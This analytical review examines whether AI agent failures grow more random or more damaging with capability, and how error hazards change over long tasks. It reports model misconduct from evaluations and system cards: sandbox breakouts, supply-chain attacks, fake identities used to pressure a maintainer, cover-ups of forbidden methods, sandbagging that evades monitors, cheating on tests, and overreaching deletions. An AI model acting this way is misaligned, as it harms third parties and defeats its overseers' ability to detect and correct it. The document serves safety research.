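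The variance in this experiment, however, is different from the variance of an agent whose failures change between attempts at the same task. The networks ran at a temperature of zero, so each always took the same path from the same starting point. Their endpoints varied across 4,096 different starting points.

The remaining evidence for the strong view is the survey from Sohl-Dickstein's essay. Four people drew up lists of 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence usually ranked lower for coherence. These rankings reflect the impressions of only 11 raters, and the raters had to judge coherence by both how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A company that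 sells a thousand products does badly by the first standard even if it is well run.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found the reverse of what the strong view predicts. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require an agent to look up and combine facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and the most consistent, with an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions in ten runs, compared with 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. However, the Princeton researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so the relationship between size and consistency seems to depend on the models and the measure.

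### Accidents and wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail on complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that serve no stable goal. Their blog gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. A central concern of AI safety research is the contrasting danger that a highly capable system will steadily pursue a goal its developers never intended.

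They make an exception for badly specified rewards. They split bias into two parts:

bias = deviation of the model from its training objective + deviation of that objective from what the developers wanted

As models become more capable, variance and the first part should shrink towards zero. The second part need not shrink, because a better model may pursue the flawed objective more successfully. For example, if training rewards a coding agent for passing tests, a stronger agent may become consistently better at cheating on them. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks contained no meaningful flaw of this kind, so their experiments don't show how common such flaws are. Such flaws may well be common on long tasks, where success is harder to define. Hägele and colleagues recommend relatively more research on them and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what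 the developers wanted.

An accident can be as severe as a deliberate act. Hägele and colleagues assume that failures become more severe as people give AI larger tasks, but they do not test this.

The 2023 essay went further and suggested that superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal is unlikely. In the online discussion, a commenter reconstructed the argument as the claim that the weak have nothing to fear from the powerful, because a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently, and more powerful agents are less coherent. The commenter called this obviously wrong. Humans are a counterexample, since they are probably less single-minded than most animals but have driven many species to extinction.

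### Criticism and a change of name

The best-known criticism of the 2026 study is RobertM's post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He thinks that the study could honestly have reported a link between randomness and task length, but that its claims about model size and future AI go well beyond the evidence.

RobertM's main complaint is about the word "incoherence", which the first version of the study used for the variance share. In ordinary English it suggests confusion or an inability to follow a plan. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever makes a mistake. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. A commenter added that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, so a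 perfect player could also look incoherent.

RobertM also objects to the claim that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". He points out that in most experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Gemma3, it fell in four of the five question groups and rose slightly only in the hardest. He gives the artificial experiment almost no weight, because the smallest networks missed the lowest point through lack of ability, not because they were optimizing for something else.

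Another criticism is that the study leaves out deception. A model with a hidden goal might answer correctly whenever it suspects a test and act on the goal only later. Its measured errors would be few and could be random, so no one could detect the goal from them.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that coherent optimisers are hard to build. A language model is a dynamical system (one whose state changes step by step according to a rule), and almost no dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. RobertM answers that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. Developers are also working hard to train models that can pursue difficult goals over long periods.

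One of the study's defenders argued that a very capable system with the wrong goal would pursue it competently, and so would fail in the same way each time. If so, failures that are mostly variance are some evidence against this danger, though the same commenter thought it fair to call that evidence extremely weak. That seems about right, given that the models were already more than a year old by late 2026 and the tasks were an hour or less.

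A member of the research team replied that some of the criticism was fair and parts of the text had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. The revised paper and blog post use "error-incoherence" instead, and the post now describes the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent. The paper's abstract still includes the claim about "several settings".

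The reply also distinguished error-incoherence from consistency within a single run, which the team did not study. On a long task, an agent might spend one run merging customer records that should stay separate and another deleting backups to save space. Its failures would look random across runs, but in each run it could persistently carry out its mistaken plan. Error-incoherence therefore doesn't show that an agent is too disorganised to do serious damage.

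The measure also combines failures that have different causes. An agent may read a warning early in a task and lose track of it hours later. It may never look for the warning, although asking the user one question would have revealed it. Or it may have the warning in view and go ahead anyway. Researchers could separate these causes by repeating the warning just before the risky step and, if that doesn't help, prompting the agent to gather more information first. Failures that persisted after both changes would point to a problem with the agent's judgment or goals. If lost warnings were the main cause, that would explain why errors grow more random as tasks get longer, and reminders might prevent many of them. *SEAM* found that models heed a fact much less often when they read it several screens earlier, which makes this explanation plausible, but nobody has run the full comparison.

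### Random and consistent failures on a long task

Random failures can be better or worse than consistent ones, depending mainly on whether the user can safely try again. Suppose two agents each fail 20% of the time. Agent C has a 20% chance of failing any task, while Agent D always fails the same fifth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest.

| | Agent C (random) | Agent D (consistent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
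| Success with one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Success by majority vote of three attempts | 89.6% | 80% |
| Success with three attempts and a reliable way to pick a good one | 99.2% | 80% |
| Tasks with at least one harmful run in three, if every failure does harm | 48.8% | 20% |

C is clearly better if the attempts run in a separate copy of the system. If they run on the live system and every failure does damage, repeating the task makes C more dangerous but doesn't change how many tasks D harms.

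Hägele and colleagues tested the benefit of repetition by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, averaging eight answers would cut the stronger model's error by 70%, from 0.05 to 0.015, but the weaker model's by only 44%, from 0.30 to about 0.17. So if errors do become more random as models improve, repetition will remove a larger share of them. However, Hägele and colleagues warn that repetition is often impractical for agents, because they usually can't reset the state of the world between attempts.

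An agent can still repeat a decision before acting on it. For example, three copies could each judge whether it is safe to delete an old database, with the deletion going ahead only if all three agree. If each copy approves 10% of unsafe deletions, and their errors are independent, all three will approve only 0.1% of them. If they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 10%. Copies that read the same flawed record of earlier work are likely to share some errors, so the check would probably work better if each copy examined the database for itself.

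Consistent failures are also harder to recognise by comparing attempts. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to stop a program from rounding prices, and the agent misreads this as a request to warn customers about the rounding. Five runs might produce nearly identical, well-written changes that are all wrong. A reviewer who took the similarity as a sign of quality would be more confident in the wrong change than after a single run.

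Mehta found that agents were usually more accurate when their runs agreed. When an agent followed no more than two different sequences of actions in ten runs, its accuracy was between 82% and 87%, depending on the model. When it followed four or more, accuracy was between 41% and 65%. But on the 36 hardest questions, agreement was a poor guide. Models behaved consistently in 61 cases on these questions, and the scoring program marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in different words, which leaves about 36 real errors, or 60% of the 61 cases. Mehta chose these questions for their low accuracy, so many errors were inevitable, but a user who relied on disagreement between runs as a warning would have missed the errors in these consistent cases.

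Consistent failures are easier to discover in advance, so a user can learn which tasks to keep from the agent, while a rare random failure may not show up in any trial. But when many people use the same model, consistent failures can do more damage at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent to move their records. If it has an independent 1% chance of destroying each database, about ten companies will lose their data. If there is instead a 1% chance that a flaw in the model makes it destroy every database, the expected loss is still ten databases, but there is a 1% chance of losing all 1,000. The companies could avoid most of that loss by starting at different times and stopping after the first failure.

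Comparing attempts at a long task is difficult because many of the differences don't matter. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave agents the same multi-step tasks several times. The agents scored 0.87 out of 1 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. Even when they used the same sequence of tools, their written answers were identical less than 5% of the time. A check that flagged every difference would raise constant false alarms.

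However, users may not need to repeat the whole task. Yagubyan found that 60% of the differences in behaviour began in the first two steps. If that also holds for longer tasks, a user could run an agent several times for a few steps, compare its choices and continue only once they agree. Some of the disagreement also comes from ambiguous instructions, which made agents' inputs to their tools 28% less consistent than structured ones did. In those cases, clarifying the request would be more efficient than repeatedly rerunning the agent.

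## The case that a more competent agent does more damage when it goes wrong

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete old customer records, and the agent wrongly assumes this includes an archive it has no permission to change. A weak agent tries to delete the archive, gets an error message and stops. A stronger agent finds another way to get access. It deletes the archive, then adjusts the three other systems that used it so that they keep running. Because those systems show no errors, the engineer doesn't find out about the deletion until a month later.

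Both agents misread the request in the same way. The stronger one did more damage because it could get past the obstacle, work in more systems and leave everything looking normal. The argument requires only that the skills an agent uses to carry out a good plan also help it carry out a bad one. The stronger agent doesn't have to choose a bolder plan or make more mistakes.

### Obstacles between a mistake and its damage

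The compounding formula that explains why small gains in accuracy let an agent finish much longer tasks applies to harmful tasks too. If an agent has to get past n obstacles before it can do damage, and gets past each one with probability q regardless of the others, its chance of getting past all of them is q^n. The obstacles might be permissions, filters, technical difficulties or people who have to approve a change. Here is a hypothetical case with four of them:

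| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which it starts on a harmful course | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of getting past each obstacle | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of getting past all four | 6% | 81% |
| Runs that end in damage | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The stronger agent goes wrong a fifth as often as the weaker one but does damage 2.6 times as often. It would have to go wrong about a thirteenth as often as the weaker one to do damage no more often.

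Without the obstacles, the ranking reverses, and the stronger agent does damage in 2% of runs while the weaker one does damage in 10%. A lot of damage takes no skill. An agent that already has permission to delete a database can do it with one command, and in Khurdi's tests on simulated company systems, the smallest model did damage on the most tasks. So the argument is strongest for harm that requires getting past obstacles, such as an intrusion into another company's network, and weakest where a user has given the agent every permission at the start.

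### What the developers say

Among developers, Anthropic states the argument most clearly, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that point, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what its developers intended, but also considers it the model with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, calls this admission one of the most important sentences in the card.

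Anthropic compares a more capable model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and follow that guide to more remote places. The extra danger can outweigh the extra care. Anthropic gives three reasons why the same can happen with a model. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding. It often works in ways that an ordinary user finds harder to follow, so casual supervision catches less. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more freedom and check on it less. A test that gives every model the same task and permissions would not measure this last effect, which depends on how people use the model.

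Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions at a "uniquely low rate", but that these actions tended to have "more dramatic unwanted consequences" than those of less capable models. The evidence is a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended similar jobs for all users, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal material that a user had wanted to keep private. In a third, a simulated user told it to break out of a secured computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

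Only some of these incidents needed a highly capable model. An older model with the same permissions could have ended everyone's jobs just as easily, but it probably couldn't have broken out of the secured computer. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview more permissions and less supervision than earlier models, and it published no severity scores for comparing them. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a well-behaved model can still fail badly, but weaker evidence that capability alone made the failures worse.

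Anthropic attributes the trouble to Mythos Preview's greater capabilities and the new uses they allowed. On every test that isolated the model's inclinations, all versions appeared less risky than Claude Opus 4.6. Those tests were weaker for long tasks, because Anthropic's automated audits struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred. When Anthropic first put the early versions to work internally, it did not know how risky they were. In a separate risk report, Anthropic adds that the model's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions.

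OpenAI takes a similar position in *Path to Astra*, which describes the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model. It treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model itself as the two routes to severe cyber harm.

### How far an agent can get

The strongest evidence that newer models can get past more obstacles comes from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with modern defences and no deliberately planted weakness, and told agents to gain control of its research systems. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

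Compounding may explain why the change was so abrupt. If a network has 20 obstacles, an agent that gets past each of them 80% of the time will reach the end in about 1% of attempts. An agent that gets past each of them 99% of the time will reach the end in about 82%.

The conditions favoured the agents. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A fault in the set-up gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Because AISI told the agents to attack, the test measures how far they could get if they went wrong but doesn't measure how often they would go wrong.

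### Different models in the same situation

Another AISI test is more relevant to the question because it measures what models do when nobody has asked for an attack. The agent works on a difficult cybersecurity challenge. Earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate all of the agent's tools, so it can't reach any real system. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

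GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. If every model had the same number of runs, the percentages imply at least 48 runs each. With 48, GPT-6 Astra would have completed 14 attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol 3, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

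The rate of completed attacks reflects both willingness and skill, since a model that tried to attack and failed would count the same as one that never tried. Skill alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because AISI found that GPT-6 Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Comparing the share of attempts that each model completed would separate the two. The distinction hardly matters to someone whose software is attacked, but it matters for the reach argument, which predicts a gap even between equally willing models.

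GPT-6 Astra was more cautious than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, in one respect. It often asked for permission before attacking, which they never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. Asking first works only if the agent waits and someone is there to answer, and often nobody is there when a task runs overnight.

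Clear instructions made the behaviour much less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from AISI's pre-release testing. GPT-6 Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% in AISI's later report, so the rate seems to depend on how the test is run or scored, and neither figure is a good estimate of how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

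AISI's main reservation is that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think the environment was simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a live system. AISI could not rule this out, but noted that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

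AISI had already collected evidence from the live internet unintentionally. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and some of the agents took action against real people and organisations. The table uses the counts from AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
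| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It added that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

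These numbers are weak evidence for comparing models. Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from different developers, so they differ in much more than capability. The nine runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found them and reused what it had left behind. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' classifiers and given no instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, though agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

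AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. If so, the danger would be greatest on tasks at the limit of a model's ability. A strong model would reach that limit on harder tasks, where it has many more options when stuck than a weak model has on easy ones.

Milder forms of misconduct don't become more common with capability. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI measured how often models tried to solve cybersecurity tasks by forbidden shortcuts. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear trend in either direction and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. The rates are lower bounds, because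 the monitor may have missed some cheating.

AISI still expects the consequences to grow, because a more capable model may find shortcuts that are more damaging and harder to detect. By these figures, Mythos Preview cheated a little over half as often as GPT-5.4, so it would do more expected harm if its average attempt were more than 1.8 times as damaging as GPT-5.4's. AISI did not measure the damage per attempt, so this part of the argument remains a prediction. A more damaging attempt might resemble one case in which a configuration error made a task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The system's security held.

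Business simulations could test the argument outside hacking. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, compared early versions of Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos versions acted more aggressively when told to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting. If competence makes failures more damaging, we would expect weak models to bankrupt such a business and strong ones to make money by mistreating customers or rivals. The Andon Labs comparison is too narrow to show this change, since all three models date from 2026 and aggressive competition need not break any rule.

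### Damage that nobody notices

Concealing a failure makes it more severe by delaying its discovery. If a faulty program corrupts 100 records a day, an engineer who notices the next morning has 100 to repair, and one who notices after a month has 3,000.

During internal testing, early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. In one case, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method it knew was forbidden. It did not disclose this, tried to solve the problem again, and reasoned that its final answer must not be too accurate. In another, it took steps to keep unauthorised changes to files out of the project's history. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic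 found no clear case in the final version, and when it monitored coding sessions, it found cover-ups in fewer than one in a million.

Hidden misconduct can also lead people to trust an agent with more than it can handle. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 because little data remained for the longest tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust. But if nobody had noticed the cheating, the model would have appeared able to handle tasks about 24 times as long as it could when cheating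 counted as failure, and a company that believed the higher figure might have left it unsupervised for far too long.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found it reassuring that such conduct was still fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post, but says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

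GPT-6 Astra, released just over two months later, fits the pattern that METR described. OpenAI reports that the model violates restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that its written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the model's system card, calls fewer violations combined with better hiding "exactly the scary combination".

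The worry applies more to quiet misconduct than to sudden destruction. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. Deliberately poor research is much harder to detect because it can look like an honest mistake. Asking the agent is also unreliable, since the models in AISI's study of cheating did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

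### Whether judgement keeps pace

A model capable enough to get past a safeguard may also be capable enough to understand why the safeguard exists. On this view, it is too pessimistic to assume that the hypothetical stronger agent starts on a harmful course in 2% of its runs, because better judgement and better training could reduce that rate faster than the damage per failure increases.

The largest comparison supporting this argument comes from OpenAI. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continue the same conversations for one turn, with a simulator supplying the results of their actions. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 1 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Neither model reached level 4, which covers actions that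 are part of a broader harmful plan.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with level 1 or 2 misconduct | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks with level 3 misconduct | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Level 3 as a share of all misconduct | 0.69% | 0.46% |

Severe misconduct fell by more than half. The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that when GPT-6 Astra misbehaved, it was somewhat less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do so severely, which is the opposite of what the reach argument implies. But the difference is barely statistically significant, and the scale measures how objectionable an action was, not how much damage it would have done. A single turn also gives an agent little time to get past a series of obstacles.

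GPT-6 Astra's lower rate could also be partly because its reasoning, which OpenAI used to judge misconduct, reveals less. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe cases but only 40% of GPT-6 Astra's. The true numbers would then be about 81 and 85, which is no improvement. The whole gap would disappear only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch GPT-6 Astra's cases, which would be a very large drop. GPT-6 Astra also voiced suspicion of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but excluding the tasks where either model did so left the gap about the same.

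GPT-6 Astra also misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests in the system card. In one, OpenAI had the agents encounter a simulated message board with posts urging them to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo warned that low rates like this are not substantial evidence of good alignment, because GPT-6 Astra so often wrote that it was being tested.

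The same two models rank in opposite orders on routine coding and in AISI's simulated attacks. Both results could be right. Few coding tasks give an agent a reason to attack someone else's software, while AISI's test combined a very hard goal, a record of failure and an apparent way out. A model could easily have better judgement in most situations and still do more damage in the few where it decides to keep going. A company that uses agents for routine work would then be safer with GPT-6 Astra, but one that leaves an agent alone for days with a nearly impossible task and an open network connection might not be.

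Training seems able to reduce severe misconduct without reducing capability. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times in response to the internal incidents, and all the severe incidents it observed came before some of its most effective changes. Deceptive behaviour in Anthropic's tests fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6. But when outside testers began a session with fabricated turns in which the model was already sabotaging its safeguards, Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Anthropic still advised its first customers not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

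## Whether the chance of error rises or falls as a task goes on

An agent that goes wrong in the tenth hour of a task has more work to lose than one that goes wrong in the first. How often agents fail late depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error in the next minute or step, given none so far. If the rate falls during a task, an agent that gets through the first hour will probably finish, but if it rises, most failures come late. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether the rate rises or falls from the same METR data, mainly because the data show whether a run succeeded but not when it failed.

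### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, that the hazard rate stays constant. He measured time in the minutes a human would need for the task. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the same as METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model is a continuous version of the compounding formula.

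It also predicts the 80% horizon:

2^(−t/h) = 0.8, so t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. He also found that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study that produced the data, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. That is a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25, so the models were all below the predicted ratio.

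The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5. METR originally estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the ratio depends only on how steeply that curve falls, which is hard to estimate for a single model.

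### A hazard that seems to fall

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6, which would mean that the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. For humans, k was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but k had hardly changed.

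On a Weibull curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.322^(1/k). A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, and Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 would need a k of about 0.48. Yet Hamilton's estimate of k for that model was similar to the estimates for the other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise.

He also warned that the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. So nobody can say with much confidence how long a task an agent could complete 99% of the time, although a lot of useful work requires at least that level of reliability.

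### Easy and hard tasks in one average

The hazard can seem to fall even if it is constant on every task. Suppose a model has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks, perhaps because they need knowledge it lacks, and a half-life of 10 hours on the other 70%. The mix is the same at every task length.

| Task length | Success, hard tasks | Success, easier tasks | Success, all tasks | Constant hazard with the same 50% horizon |
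| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 71% | 99% | 90% | 98% |
| 26 minutes | 41% | 97% | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 13% | 93% | 69% | 87% |
| 4 hours 51 minutes | 0% | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0% | 50% | 35% | 24% |

The model's 80% horizon is 26 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4 hours 51 minutes, almost the same as METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Short hard tasks lower the 80% horizon. At greater lengths the model already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so extra length reduces its success only on the easier ones. The apparent hazard therefore falls from 1.1% per minute to 0.12%, even though the hazard on each individual task does not fall as the agent works.

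Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if METR's fitted curve puts the 80% horizon at no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, constant hazards that differ between tasks can reproduce the curve exactly. Under the same condition, hazards that rise within each task can also do so, given a suitable mix of difficulties. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio is well below a quarter, so its curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. Hamilton's low values of k therefore don't show that agents become less likely to make an error as a task goes on.

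There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ this much in difficulty. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the model either always succeeded or always failed at the task. If runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of sets. Zhao also cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for such differences changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. In the example above, the 80% horizon on the easier tasks alone would be over three hours.

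### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty. If the hazard rises, both short runs are more likely to succeed than the long one, because the second short run starts at the low initial hazard while the long run continues at a higher one. If the hazard falls, the long run is more likely to succeed. Comparing the curve for two successes with the curve for one therefore gives information that the curve for one success alone does not.

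A simple version of this comparison suggests a rising hazard. Zhao reports Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in four attempts out of four. Averaged over models, this length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If the hazard were constant, it would be four times shorter.

Zhao then analysed two METR data releases more fully, covering 33 models in the older release and 20 in the newer. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five frontier models in the older release, the evidence favoured a rising hazard. The median estimate of k for frontier models was about 2.6 in the older release and 1.9 in the newer. At a k of 2, the hazard doubles when the elapsed time doubles.

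Correlated errors could produce the same pattern. If a server fault ruins every run in a batch, the runs agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and their agreement shows up in the analysis as a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches. The result held for all five frontier models in the older release, but only for three of the five that could be tested this way in the newer one. This check would not detect a correlation that persisted across batches. A correlation of between 0.26 and 0.77, depending on the model, would be enough to bring the estimate back to a constant hazard.

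The result also depends on how METR measured task length. On the tasks in the newer release that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten frontier models showed a clearly rising hazard.

Even a solid result could mean either that agents become more error-prone as they work or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent from the first minute. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because no task appears at two lengths. Zhao recommends cutting the same task off at several points, running each version repeatedly, and inserting errors to see how agents respond.

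### The same kind of task at several lengths

Mittal came closer to this design by varying the number of steps in artificial tasks. Besides the hidden chain of links, the tasks included keeping account balances, tracking a variable through reassignments and editing a short string. Nine models produced 10,664 runs. The models of known size ranged from 1.2 to 671 billion parameters. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

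Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but the hazard is the chance of a fatal error among agents that haven't yet made one, whereas the averages also include agents that have. Suppose an agent has a constant 3% chance of making a fatal error at each step of a 30-step task, and gets that step and every later one wrong. Average accuracy would fall from 85% in the first ten steps to 46% in the last ten, even though the hazard stayed the same. Since Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from an error, this effect probably explains at least part of the decline.

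The chain task gives better evidence of a rising hazard. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of an 8-link chain in 87% of runs. With a constant hazard, it should have reached the end of a 16-link chain in about 76% of runs, but it did so in only 13%. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 both succeeded on 67% of 8-link chains, which implies about 44% at 16 links, but their actual rates were 0% and 27%. Judging by the rates, there were probably only 15 runs for each combination of model and length, but chance is unlikely to explain shortfalls as large as those for Qwen and Llama.

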